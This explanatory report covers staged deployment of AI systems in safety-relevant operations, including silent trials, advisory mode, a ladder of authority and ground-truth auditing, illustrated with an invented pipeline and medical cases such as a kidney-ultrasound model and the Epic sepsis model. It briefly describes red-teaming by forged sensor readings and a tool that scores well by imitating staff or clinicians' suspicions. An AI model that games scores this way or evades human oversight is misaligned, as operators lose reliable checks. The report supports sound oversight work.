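# Advisory-mode deployment and stress testing of AI systems before they are given authority over safety-relevant operations

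## What advisory mode is and why authority is granted in steps

In advisory mode, an AI system makes recommendations inside a working operation, and people take every action. Control-room staff, doctors or engineers can reject its recommendations. Organisations use advisory mode as a stage of testing, after trials that cannot affect the operation and before they let the system act. Alongside it, they run stress tests, in which they deliberately create rare, faulty or extreme conditions. Both help them decide how much *authority* to give the system, meaning what it may do without a person's approval. They may allow it only to observe, to observe and recommend, to carry out an action once a person has approved it, or to act alone.

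The decision matters most where the operation is safety-relevant, meaning that a wrong or missing action can injure people or damage property. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) published guidance on this with seven partner agencies, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the computers and controllers that run physical equipment, and CISA and ASD's ACSC give dams, wastewater treatment and road traffic as examples. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) applies a similar test to single components, treating part of a water, gas or electricity network as a safety component if its failure may endanger health, safety or property. By that test, how software is used matters more than how it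 is designed. An anomaly detector is safety-relevant if it can trip a pump, but hardly so if it feeds a monthly maintenance report. Hospitals and online services that people depend on also count as safety-relevant settings.

### A pipeline as the running example

In this invented example, a company has a tool that monitors a pipeline and may one day close valves by itself. Each month the tool reviews 2,000 suspicious events, such as a dip in pressure or a mismatch between the flow at two stations. Ten of them are real leaks, and the other 1,990 have harmless causes, such as a pump starting up or a stuck sensor. The tool detects 95% of the leaks and dismisses 98% of the harmless events.

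A *miss* is a real event that the system fails to report. This tool misses one leak every two months on average. A *false alarm* is a report of an event that did not happen. The tool raises about 40 false alarms a month (two per cent of 1,990) and makes 9.5 correct reports, so roughly one report in five is correct. CISA and ASD's ACSC ask operators to understand how false alarms relate to the base rate of real events for any AI system they rely on. Counting either kind of error requires *ground truth*, the best available record of what actually happened, such as the report of a crew that inspected the pipe.

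If the tool misses a leak, oil or gas keeps escaping until somebody notices, and it can catch fire, contaminate a river or kill people nearby. A needless shutdown cuts off customers downstream, who may include a power station or a hospital that heats its wards with gas, and a valve that closes too fast can send a pressure surge back along the pipe and damage it. Unlike many machines, a pipeline can't default safely to stopping. Closing the valves on every alarm would shut the line needlessly more than once a day, but waiting for certainty would let leaks continue.

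### Why a good score on stored data does not license action

The tool classifies 98% of events correctly, but overall accuracy is misleading here because a tool that dismissed every event would be right 99.5% of the time without ever finding a leak. Reporting separate figures for leaks and harmless events fixes this problem, but it does not fix the stored data.

Live data can differ from stored data in ways that nobody has thought to check. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts obstructed kidneys in infants. Its AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it) fell from 0.90 to 0.50, no better than chance, when the investigators ran it on new patients. Stored data can also be wrong. An archive of leaks identifies only the leaks that somebody found, and it may well list the others as harmless events. A tool that misses the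 same leaks as the old staff is then scored as correct.

A second difficulty is that a log records what happened after the actions people took and contains almost nothing about the actions they avoided. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) shows the effect in a pricing simulation, where evaluation on logged data ranked candidate policies incorrectly when the log did not cover the situations those policies led to. If the pipeline's staff have always called a field crew before closing a valve, their log holds almost no cases of immediate closure, and replaying it will not reveal the pressure surge that immediate closure can cause.

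It also matters what a score counts. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI systems that help engineers run cloud services. On OpenRCA 2.0, a benchmark it cites, systems name a correct faulty service in 76.0% of cases but the complete set of root causes in only 20.7%. The first figure may be good enough for a system that tells an engineer where to look, but a system that restarts whatever it has named needs to come closer to identifying the complete set.

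Zhao and colleagues warn that people may mistake offline accuracy for evidence that a system can run unattended in production. They therefore classify each system by the authority it exercised when its developers evaluated it, even if its design allows more. Of the 22 language-model systems in their audit, 14 only advise, six also choose their own queries but cannot change anything, and two can make changes. Neither of those two has a controlled measurement of its outcomes in production. This authority does not depend on the model's size or fluency. A better model makes mistakes less often, but the damage one mistake can do depends on what the organisation has connected the model to.

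### The ladder of authority

The usual approach is to grant authority in steps. A *promotion* is a decision to give a system more authority, and a *demotion* is a decision to give it less. Most published schemes fit on the following ladder.

| Step | Who sees the output | Who acts | What an error can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on stored data | Developers and testers | Nobody; the events are over | Mislead the people who decide on the next step |
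| Test rig or simulator | Developers and testers | The system, on simulated or isolated equipment | Damage the rig |
| Silent trial | Evaluators, but nobody who makes decisions in the operation | Staff and existing controls, as before | Nothing directly, though the connection to live data carries some risk |
| Advisory mode | The people who decide | The same people | Lead them to a wrong action, distract them, or reassure them wrongly |
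| Action after approval | The person who approves | The system, after approval of each action | Cause a wrong action if the approver overlooks the mistake |
| Limited action alone | Supervisors, often only afterwards | The system, within set limits; people outside them | Cause harm before anyone can step in, up to those limits |
| Full production use | Supervisors, mainly through monitoring and exceptions | The system, across its whole task | Cause harm across the whole task, repeatedly, until somebody notices |

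The first three steps give the system no power over the operation and differ in how closely the test resembles real work. From advisory mode upwards, the work is real and the steps differ in how much authority the system has.

On a test rig, engineers can let the system act and watch what follows. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to begin with simple test equipment and then move to more realistic set-ups with hardware in the loop, where real controllers run against a simulated process. Most stress tests, such as cutting off the pipeline tool's pressure sensor while a pump starts, are best done on a rig because few companies would risk rupturing a working pipeline to test software. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (2026) proposes a simulated plant that includes maintenance work, false positives and late sensor data as well as attacks, and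 cautions that a system learns the wrong behaviour from a simulation without realistic workload and delay. *Red teaming* is testing in which people or programs try to make the system fail, as an adversary would, for example by forging readings so that a leak resembles a pump start.

A silent trial moves the system to live data. *STEP* (2026), on AI for pathology laboratories, defines it strictly as running a frozen system on new cases at the site where it will be used, with its predictions hidden from clinicians. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports such a trial in the British health service. Reviewers examined the outputs afterwards and used the findings to choose settings and prepare the safety documents. The risk is low but not zero, since any link to a control network can add traffic or open a path for an attacker.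 CISA and ASD's ACSC therefore prefer designs that push data out of the network and give the AI system no standing access to it. Another drawback is that if the pipeline tool detects a leak the control room has missed, the control room is not told.

In advisory mode the system can do harm only through people, but that harm can still be considerable. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, may lead staff to follow a wrong recommendation or to take the lack of an alarm as a sign that all is well. Forty false alarms a month also use up attention that staff need for the ten leaks.

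*Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) shows how small the difference between this step and the next may be. The assistant would help operators of a particle detector at CERN, the European physics laboratory. At first it could only read measurements, alarm histories and manuals. Later it could propose commands from a short list pre-approved by experts, such as resetting certain circuit boards under known safe conditions. The operator would see the reason for each command and a preview of the exact low-level operations, and would have to confirm it. A separate rule-based program would then check the state of the equipment and block the command if, for example, another alarm contradicted it. This second check matters because operators who have confirmed many correct proposals may stop reading new ones carefully.

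Once the system acts alone, its *operating envelope*, the stated conditions, tasks and actions for which an organisation has tested and approved it, replaces some of the approver's checks. The pipeline company might let its tool close valves only on one rural section, where gas can take another route, and only when two independent sensors agree. Zhao and colleagues recommend starting with actions that are frequent, reversible and easy to check automatically. Closing a valve on a main line meets none of these criteria well, which is a reason to expect the tool to stay in advisory mode there for a long time.

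Not every system is meant to reach full production use, where its output routinely and directly affects the operation without those narrow limits. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, production deployments confine learned controllers to one component and keep the surrounding system in place. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* finds high autonomy acceptable in critical infrastructure only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take back control in time, and it reserves strategic and high-consequence decisions for people. CISA and ASD's ACSC think large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for operational technology.

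### "Shadow", "silent" and "advisory"

The names of the middle steps are a nuisance. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, which identified 75 such trials from the years 2015 to 2025, found wide variance in terminology, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* concludes that the method is not yet standardised either. Plain synonyms do no damage. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, list "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" as other names for the silent trial. Confusion begins where one name covers trials with different risks:

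- In *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (2026), a "shadow-mode pilot" includes review of the live output by security analysts, so the trial is visible to the people who do the work.
- In *Stepping Out of the Shadows* (2024), "shadow mode" is a training method in which the learning system takes control of the equipment in more and more situations.
- The "advisor mode" of *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) runs a controller beside the record of an old production batch. That is a test on stored data, and no operator receives any advice.
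- *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) describes a "silent deployment" in which nurses and doctors read the chatbot's answers after they had settled their own decisions. The answer came too late to affect that patient's case, but it could still colour the next decision.

Here, a *silent trial* means running a system on live data without showing its output to the people who make the decisions. *Advisory mode* means showing the system's recommendations to people who may reject them and who take every action themselves. These definitions apply even when a source uses different labels, and none of the four examples above meets the definition of a silent trial.

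### What a step has to prove

Schemes differ in the steps they include. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes a path from offline evaluation through simulator tests, replay and a silent trial to a "canary", a small live deployment with guardrails. People don't weigh the system's advice at any stage, which makes some sense where the system is to replace another automatic controller. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), which covers office and service work shared between people and AI agents, uses three modes. The system first records its output without delivering it, then delivers it with a person reviewing every result, and finally delivers it under a policy that sets what people review.

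Granting authority in steps does little good if systems advance by default, so the test for promotion matters more than the number of levels. Shahid and colleagues require evidence and a human signature but leave the thresholds to each field. Zhao and colleagues limit each claim to the highest level at which someone has tested it. *Safe-SDL* (2026), which covers laboratories where AI plans the experiments and machines carry them out, sets a threshold for bounded autonomy, typically hundreds of incident-free operations in a row.

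On the pipeline, a silent trial of 400 events would contain two real leaks on average. A much worse tool that detected only 70% of leaks would still catch both about half the time, and its record would then show no missed leaks. The company could learn something useful about false alarms from such a trial, because it would have seen several, but almost nothing about missed leaks, the error that kills people. Even from a longer silent trial, it would not learn how its staff respond to the tool's advice or what the pipe does when a valve closes within seconds. Before each increase in the tool's authority, the company therefore has to ask what evidence supports that particular step.

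## Silent trials: running on live data without affecting the operation

A silent trial tests only whether the system performs as well on the operation's live data as it did on stored data. Hospitals have published detailed accounts of such trials, including some that went badly, and the same procedure would suit the pipeline company.

### The procedure

1. The company freezes the model, its settings and the code that prepares its data. If the developers change any of these, the count starts again, since the earlier results describe a system that no longer exists. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*, describe how the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto registers each component of a model to keep track of versions.
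2. It copies the live inputs as they arrive, with their gaps and delays. A hospital record may hold two times for one temperature reading: when somebody took it and when somebody entered it. Yan and colleagues suggest using the entry time, because a live model has no access to the reading before then. The pipeline archive sets the same trap if some readings reached the control room hours late.
3. It records every output with the time, before anybody knows the outcome. The log has to include the events that the tool dismissed, since any missed leaks are among them. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026), which outlines a silent trial for a model that helps choose heart-rhythm drugs, adds that evaluators should check for slow answers, missing data and patients of a kind the model does not support.
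4. It keeps the output from control-room staff. If they saw an alarm, they might send a crew to a place they would otherwise have ignored, and the company could no longer tell what they would have found without the tool. The company also needs a rule for an evaluator who notices a leak that the control room has missed. The evaluator should obviously warn the staff, but should then mark the case as no longer blind.
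5. Later, it joins outputs to outcomes. This can be harder than it sounds. McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues (2026), in *From prediction to practice*, wanted to predict which patients at the University Hospital of Zurich would miss an MRI appointment. The booking system stored a history of status changes, and they had to work out from it who had turned up. Their first attempt matched hand-checked records only 59.0% of the time, and it took repeated corrections to reach 99.7%.
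6. It compares the results with thresholds that it fixed in advance.

One of the two decisions in the last step is the cut-off, the score above which the system raises an alert. Yan and colleagues give a hypothetical example with 930 cases over ten months. A cut-off of 0.192 produces about 49 alerts a month and catches 75% of the real events, while one of 0.586 produces about seven and catches 19%. The clinical team chooses between them based on how many alerts it can handle and how much harm a missed event does. If evaluators choose after seeing the trial's results, they will tend to pick a cut-off that happens to suit those cases. McCradden and colleagues list threshold selection among the uses of a silent trial, which seems reasonable provided the team then tests the chosen cut-off on later cases.

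The other decision is the pass mark, the performance the system must reach before anyone considers promoting it. A trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London shows why it helps to write this down before the trial starts. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (Rigny, Biggart and colleagues, 2026) reports on a model that ran silently for six months on 1,052 admissions, predicting whether a child would have a short or a long stay. Its accuracy was 77.6%, against 88% on the stored test set, so the share of wrong predictions nearly doubled. Rigny and colleagues nevertheless describe the results as consistent with the test set. The lower accuracy may well be good enough for planning beds, but without a pass mark it is hard to say what result would have counted as a failure.

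### How long a trial has to run

According to Yan and colleagues, the length of a silent trial depends on how often the outcome occurs and how far ahead the model predicts. As a rough rule, the time needed in months is *n*/*r* + *d*, where *n* is the number of real events the evaluators want to see, *r* is the number that occur each month, and *d* is the delay before they learn the outcome of the last case.

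At ten leaks a month, the pipeline company would need six months to see 60 leaks, plus perhaps another month to receive the last crew reports. If a kind of leak occurs only twice a year, seeing 60 of them would take thirty years. A silent trial cannot properly test a system on events that rare, so the company would have to create them on a test rig.

The delay before an outcome is known can matter as much as the rate. In Zurich, the model made its predictions three to five working days before each appointment, so the evaluators knew within about a week whether it was right. If a model predicts death within six months, waiting for the outcomes adds half a year to the trial. To save time, *AI as an intervention* (2025) suggests measuring an earlier outcome that correlates with the one of interest. The pipeline company could use a pressure test the next day instead of the final excavation report.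 It would then learn how well the tool predicts pressure test results, which is useful only to the extent that pressure tests reveal leaks.

### The kidney-ultrasound trial

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues tested the kidney model mentioned earlier on infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. In many infants the swelling goes away, but others have an obstruction and need surgery. Doctors usually follow these children with an ultrasound every three to six months for several years, and sometimes with invasive tests that are painful and involve radiation. The model estimates from ultrasound images whether a kidney is obstructed. In the trial, a kidney counted as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery for it.

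The main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC). The curve plots the share of obstructed kidneys that the model correctly flags (its sensitivity) against the share of unobstructed kidneys that it wrongly flags, as the cut-off for flagging moves from strict to lenient. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1.0, and guessing gives 0.5.

The AUROC does not depend on a cut-off, so Kwong and colleagues also fixed one before the trial. They aimed for 90% sensitivity because missing an obstruction is especially harmful. At that cut-off, they measured specificity, the share of unobstructed kidneys that the model correctly clears.

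The model had an AUROC of 0.90 on stored scans kept out of training. From August to December 2020, it ran on new patients. A separate research team recorded the predictions, and the doctors treating the children did not see them. The trial covered 523 kidney observations from 150 children, many of whom had several scans. The AUROC fell to 0.50, and the model flagged every kidney as obstructed.

The investigators first compared the new patients with those in the stored data. The new children were younger (35 weeks on average, against 61), and a larger share of their obstructed kidneys were on the right side (42%, against 36%). Both differences were plausible explanations for the model's poor performance, but giving it each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51.

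They then found that the stored scans were processed JPEGs, while the new ones were PNGs, some processed and some not. JPEG compression, unlike PNG compression, discards some image detail. Running the new files through the old preparation steps didn't help, but when the team also saved the new images as JPEGs and read them back in, the AUROC rose to about 0.85.

| Model | Tested on | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
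|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Stored scans kept out of training | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| Original | First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Age and side added | First silent trial | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| File format matched, images only | First silent trial | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| File format matched, age and side added | First silent trial | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Retrained, images only | Second silent trial | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |
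| Retrained, age and side added | Second silent trial | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

The original test could not have revealed this fault because its scans came from the same archive as the training scans and had been through the same processing. A model that depended on the file format would score as well as one that didn't. Adding more scans from that archive would have made the score more precise without exposing the problem. A fault of this kind lies in the data pipeline, the software that carries data from the instrument to the model, and the stored data have passed only through the old version of that software.

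The reported interval around the AUROC of 0.50 also ran from 0.50 to 0.50. Random guessing would have produced a wider interval, which suggests that the model gave nearly every new image the same score, as would be expected if all the new files differed from the training files in a similar way.

If that is right, the team could have spotted the failure without waiting for any outcomes. The model had flagged about four in ten kidneys on the stored test scans, so ten flagged kidneys in a row, from ten different children, would already have been very suspicious. An operator can therefore check within days whether the live outputs roughly resemble those from the stored data, before spending months measuring accuracy.

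The choice of pass mark matters here too. Sensitivity in the first silent trial was 100%, so a pass mark of 90% sensitivity with no minimum specificity would have approved a useless model.

The recovery to 0.85 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kwong and colleagues had tried several repairs on the same 523 observations and seen the results each time. They needed new cases to confirm that the repair worked. They retrained the model on both the stored data and the first trial's data, and ran a second silent trial with 711 observations from 202 children, in which the AUROC was 0.91.

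Even then, the model at its working cut-off flagged almost half of the unobstructed kidneys, compared with 31% on the original stored scans. This false-positive rate would matter more than the AUROC to doctors hoping to spare children invasive tests. The second trial also included only 28 children with an obstruction, and the analysis treated repeated scans of the same child as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

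### A smaller fall in Zurich

The MRI study shows a more ordinary kind of decline. McMahon and colleagues trained their model on 38,141 appointments from 2015 to 2021, of which patients missed 16.6%. The model used information such as a patient's age, past attendance and reason for the scan. It was not very accurate even on stored data, where its AUROC was 0.65, and this fell to 0.61 in a 13-month "silent live test" covering 5,882 appointments. The test was also a rehearsal of the whole process, including communication with staff, so it may have been slightly less blind than the kidney trial.

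They attribute the fall partly to drift, a change over time in the data or the operation. Prostate scans made up 2–3% of appointments in the training years, 5% during the silent test and nearly 10% by the end of the project. The reason for the appointment was among the model's most useful inputs, and patients with no recorded reason were more likely to miss their appointments. The share of appointments with no recorded reason fell from about 13–15% in 2015–2019 to 5–6% by 2023. The records may simply have become more complete, in which case a missing reason would no longer mean the same thing.

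This explanation is plausible but less well supported than the one for the kidney model. The kidney team fixed the file format and saw the performance return. McMahon and colleagues show that the data changed at about the time the score fell, but they do not report testing whether retraining would restore the score. Their stored test set was also a random fifth of the appointments from the same years as the training data. Such a test hardly reveals change over time, so 0.65 was probably an optimistic estimate. Holding back the most recent year for testing instead would have given them an earlier warning.

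Detecting the two failures takes trials of different lengths. A mismatched file format can ruin every prediction from the first day, but a change in the mix of patients may take a year to show. Drift also continues after a trial ends, so the system still needs monitoring after a good result.

### Current practice and the call to make silent trials mandatory

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (*Nature Health*, 2026) found 75 silent trials among 891 articles. According to the preprint's abstract, the great majority reported technical measures such as AUC. Far fewer checked the outputs against clinical ground truth at the site, and the thoroughness of those checks varied greatly. This is a serious weakness because a hospital's records can have the same kind of gaps as the pipeline's archive of leaks. Few of the trials discussed how people would use the system.

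No formal guidelines exist for running silent trials. Lana Tikhomirov, corresponding author on a review of these trials, says in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that some relied on measures with no clinical use and others reported the bare minimum. Her co-author Melissa McCradden wants silent trials to become "a mandatory part of the process of adopting AI tools in medicine".

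McCradden leads Project CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials, which is developing guidance by international consensus. Adelaide University's *Project CANAIRI* describes a broader "translational trial" that would also cover matters such as human factors, law, cost and environmental effects. The kidney study's team had already done a little of this. They found that the application took under a minute on average to produce a prediction, and that 68% of the 44 patients and families they surveyed supported the use of AI in their care.

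The main argument for requiring silent trials is that they stop bad models before they can affect anyone. McCradden calls the silent trial the "algorithm graveyard", based on her experience at the Hospital for Sick Children. The kidney trial took place there and she co-authored it, so the best-known example and the campaign come from overlapping groups. The overlap doesn't make the example less convincing, but one example is weak evidence of how often silent trials elsewhere would find equally serious faults. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, by a separate group, also treats such trials as a bridge between development and clinical use, though it calls the evidence from them "conceptually unsettled".

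Kwong and colleagues say that to run a silent trial, a hospital needs enough patients, people with AI expertise, storage for the data and the model, and a senior clinician who can secure funding. Many hospitals would struggle to provide all this. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* reports on interviews with 27 US healthcare leaders in May and June 2026. Only 44% had a dedicated data platform or environment for testing AI tools, and 11 of the 27 named shortages of resources, budget, time or talent as a main obstacle to their AI plans. The sample is small, and it probably overstates how well prepared the sector is, because hospitals with no AI strategy are less likely to agree to be interviewed on the subject.

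Approval takes time as well. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2026) notes that a silent study in the United States usually qualifies for a faster ethics review, but that the review board must still formally decide whether the system is a medical device, which can bring further requirements. If the system is a good one, patients go without it for as long as the silent trial lasts.

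These objections apply most strongly to long trials at every site. A small hospital that sees three obstructed kidneys a year could never measure a model's sensitivity by itself, and a rule requiring it to do so would amount to a ban. The same hospital could still run the model silently for a few weeks to check that the inputs arrive correctly and the outputs look normal, which would have caught the kidney fault. Requiring a short technical run everywhere, and longer trials at sites with enough cases, is therefore easier to defend than a single rule for all.

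### Consequences and reactions that a silent trial leaves out

A silent trial, however long, cannot show how a system responds to the effects of its own actions. If the pipeline tool recommends closing a valve and nobody closes it, the tool's next inputs still come from a pipe with an open valve. Closing the valve would have raised the pressure on one side and lowered it on the other, and the tool might have mistaken those changes for a second leak.

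One advantage of a silent trial is that the system's predictions cannot change the outcomes used to score it. Once people act on predictions, the outcomes change, and Yan and colleagues point out that a correct warning can then look like a mistake because somebody prevented the event. They regard this as an open research problem. The company should therefore keep the results of the silent trial carefully as a baseline. Ordinary work can still have a similar effect. If an operator happens to lower the pressure and a weak joint holds, the tool's warning about that joint will be recorded as a false alarm.

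A silent trial also does not show how staff would react to the system. The company can count the false alarms, but it cannot learn whether staff would still investigate each alarm after a few months of false ones.

The next stage in Zurich showed that the value of a prediction can depend on what people do with it. McMahon and colleagues took the patients whom the model rated most likely to miss their appointment and had staff phone some of them with a reminder. Of the 274 patients in the group to be called, 21.9% missed the appointment, compared with 22.0% of 460 similar patients outside that group. The model had picked out people at higher than average risk, but calling them made no measurable difference. In 42% of cases nobody answered the phone. Patients who answered missed fewer appointments than those who did not (18.4% against 26.7%), but people who answer the phone may be more likely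 to turn up anyway.

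## Ground truth: deciding whether the system was right

After a silent trial, someone has to mark each output in a long log as right or wrong. Those marks can only be as accurate as the records they are based on. Even a simple fact can be hard to recover, as the attendance records in Zurich showed, and it is much harder to establish whether a buried pipe was leaking on a particular afternoon.

### Five sources of truth

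Evaluators usually take the truth from one of five sources, and each has a typical error.

| Source | Example on the pipeline | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Physical measurement | A crew digs up the pipe and inspects it | It exists only where somebody decided to measure |
| Later outcome | Oil comes to the surface within a month, or it doesn't | People may have changed the outcome by acting |
| Expert panel | Three engineers study the sensor readings | Experts can share a blind spot, and they see only what the sensors recorded |
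| The operator's own decision | The control room sent a crew, or dismissed the event | It repeats the operator's mistakes |
| Planted fault | A tester draws off oil through a side valve to imitate a leak | It may be easier to detect than a real fault, or have no effect at all |

A physical measurement is usually the best of these, but the choice of where to measure can bias it. *AI as an intervention* describes models that look for structural heart disease in an electrocardiogram (ECG), a cheap recording of the heart's electrical activity. An echocardiogram, which is an ultrasound scan, shows whether the patient has the disease, but it costs about twenty times as much, so only patients whose doctors ordered one have had it. Developers hope the models will find patients whom doctors overlook, but they can score the models only on patients who had the scan. The disease is presumably more common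 in that group, so a warning is more likely to be correct there than among everyone who has an ECG.

A later outcome is often easier to obtain, but other people's decisions can shape it. The kidney trial relied on later surgery, so its ground truth included the surgeons' judgement. A good outcome can also be misleading. Zhao and colleagues describe a payment service whose new release gradually fills its memory. Restarting part of the service speeds it up for a while, but the faulty release is still running, so the problem returns. An evaluator who took the temporary recovery as proof of the diagnosis would wrongly mark "restart it" as correct.

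Expert panels help establish facts that no instrument records, such as how a fault spread from one program to another. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, needed this information for 500 failures in a cloud application. One person, helped by software, drafted the path that each fault had taken, and two reviewers independently accepted or rejected the draft. This is quicker than asking every expert to trace the path from scratch, but a reviewer can easily accept a plausible draft that leaves something out. The reviewers agreed on 97.4% of their decisions, but because each accepted nearly every draft, they would have agreed on most of them by chance.

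A tester who plants a fault knows what went wrong, but it is hard to make the fault realistic. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted 9,152 faults in a test version of an online ticketing system with 50 small services that call one another. Only 1,430 became validated cases with an effect that users would have noticed, such as slow or failed requests. An evaluator who counted all the others as incidents would have penalised a tool for ignoring faults that did no visible harm.

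Planted faults can also be too easy to diagnose. On older public datasets, the same team tried simply picking the service that set off the most alarms. With some exceptions, this matched or beat the leading methods, because the faulty service usually had the most obvious symptoms. On the team's own harder cases, eleven published methods ranked the right service first only 21% of the time on average, and the best did so 37% of the time. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) reports that, of 542 cases screened, 56 contained no evidence of the fault and eight had contradictory labels. Only 348 passed, and these still had to be cleaned of traces of the fault-planting software that could have given away the answer.

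Zhao and colleagues add that real incidents may develop gradually, overlap with others or begin outside the company's own systems. On the pipeline, a leak planted by drawing oil off through a valve causes a sudden, clean drop in pressure, whereas a corroded pipe may seep for weeks. A tool that detects every planted leak might still miss the seepage.

### Why agreement with operators is not correctness

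The operator's own decision is the cheapest source, since the log already contains it. Mairittha, Phorncharoenmusikul and Worapradidth (2025), in *AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)*, make it part of their test for deployment. They want to expose products whose sellers advertise AI while hidden staff do most of the work, and they define α in general as the share of decisions that the AI makes alone. During a silent trial the AI decides nothing, so they calculate α from its agreement with people who cannot see its output:

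$$\alpha_{\text{shadow}} = \frac{\text{all cases} - \text{cases in which AI and human disagree}}{\text{all cases}}$$

Their procedure labels every disagreement "Human-Required" and has no step for finding out who was right. A disagreement therefore counts against the AI even when the human made the mistake. Suppose that each case has two possible answers and that operators choose the right one 90% of the time:

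| Tool | Right answers | α |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the operators exactly | 90% | 1.00 |
| Makes mistakes independently of the operators | 95% | 0.86 |
| Never makes a mistake | 100% | 0.90 |

The tool in the middle row makes half as many mistakes as the operators but has the lowest α. It disagrees with them in 140 of 1,000 cases and is right in 95 of those. If operators were right less than 80% of the time, even a perfect tool would have an α below the 0.8 target used by Mairittha and colleagues.

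Their evidence is a single case study. An older system had an α of 0.38. Its successor began at 0.45 and reached 0.85 after three rounds of re-engineering. The successor may well have left less work for people, which was the aim, but the figures don't show that its answers were better. A developer can raise α by training a tool to imitate the staff, including their mistakes.

Agreement, like overall accuracy, is misleading when real events are rare. If the control room sends crews to 50 of the month's 2,000 events, a tool that dismisses every event matches the control room's decisions 97.5% of the time.

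Disagreements are still useful for deciding where to look. The company could send a crew to every event where the tool and the control room disagree, and to a random sample of those where they agree. It needs the sample because a tool that learned from past staff decisions may well miss the same things the staff do.

### Events that nobody checked

Most of the agreements will be events that both the tool and the staff dismissed. In a year the tool reviews 24,000 events, raises alarms on 600 and dismisses the other 23,400. Crews confirm 110 of the alarms as leaks. The dismissed events are *unchecked negatives* until somebody inspects them. If nobody does, the company knows of no missed leaks and may believe that the tool found 110 out of 110.

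Suppose the company sends crews to a random 10% of the dismissed events, or 2,340, and they find one leak. This suggests about ten leaks among all the dismissed events, so the estimated detection rate is 110/(110 + 10), or about 92%.

However, one finding is weak evidence. The 95% range for the number of missed leaks, which allows for luck in the choice of sites, is one to about 56, so the detection rate could be from about 66% to over 99%. The company still can't tell whether its tool is good after a year of more than six inspections a day.

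It could make better use of the same number of visits by having crews inspect all of the 1,000 dismissed events that scored closest to the cut-off, and 1,340 of the remaining 22,400. Each leak found in the first group would count once, and each leak found in the second would count about 17 times. This gives a more precise estimate if most missed leaks score close to the cut-off, but can give a less precise one if many score far from it.

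The audit has to choose sites at random within each group. If supervisors pick sites that look suspicious, the audit will tend to miss the leaks that neither the staff nor the tool would suspect. Crews make mistakes too, so some of the 490 unconfirmed alarms may have been real leaks. Sending a second crew to some sites, without telling it what the first one found, would show how often this happens.

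### Outcomes that people changed

When staff prevent the events that a tool predicts, its score can fall sharply. Suppose the tool warns of 100 weak joints, 40 of which would fail within a month if nobody did anything. In a silent trial, 40% of its warnings prove correct if staff happen to leave those joints alone. In advisory mode, staff lower the pressure at all 100 joints and prevent 30 of the failures, so only 10% of the warnings appear correct. The score has fallen by three-quarters, even though the tool has not changed and its warnings are now helping to prevent failures. A developer who retrained the tool on this log would teach it that those warning signs are usually harmless.

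A false alarm can also be recorded as correct because the response to it caused the fault it predicted. If an operator shuts a valve after a false leak alarm and the pressure surge cracks a joint, a crew will find a leak.

In either case, evaluators need to know what staff did and when. They can also look for evidence that remains after staff act, such as a crack in a joint that held only because somebody lowered the pressure. Ignoring a random share of the warnings would give a clean comparison, but few companies would do that with joints that may burst.

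### The Epic sepsis model

People's actions can also change the data that a system reads. The best-known example is a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic, which makes software for hospital records, developed the model, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong and colleagues published an independent test of it in 2021. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that in this test the model had an AUC of 0.63 and caught 33% of cases, and that only 12% of its alerts were correct.

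Even this modest score may have overstated the model's accuracy. Doctors who suspect sepsis order blood tests and start antibiotics, and those orders enter the patient's record. A risk score that rises afterwards may only reflect the doctors' suspicion. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), using hospital stays in which 3,766 patients, or 4.9%, had sepsis. When they counted every prediction made before a patient met the formal criteria for sepsis, the AUROC was 0.62. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they excluded predictions made after clinicians had recognised the illness.

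Smith, in *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions*, quotes Tjandra explaining that a model can look strong on data from this later stage without helping clinicians. The stricter test is also harder because it gives the model less information about each patient. That added difficulty seems fair for an early-warning system, because an alert is of little use once treatment has begun.

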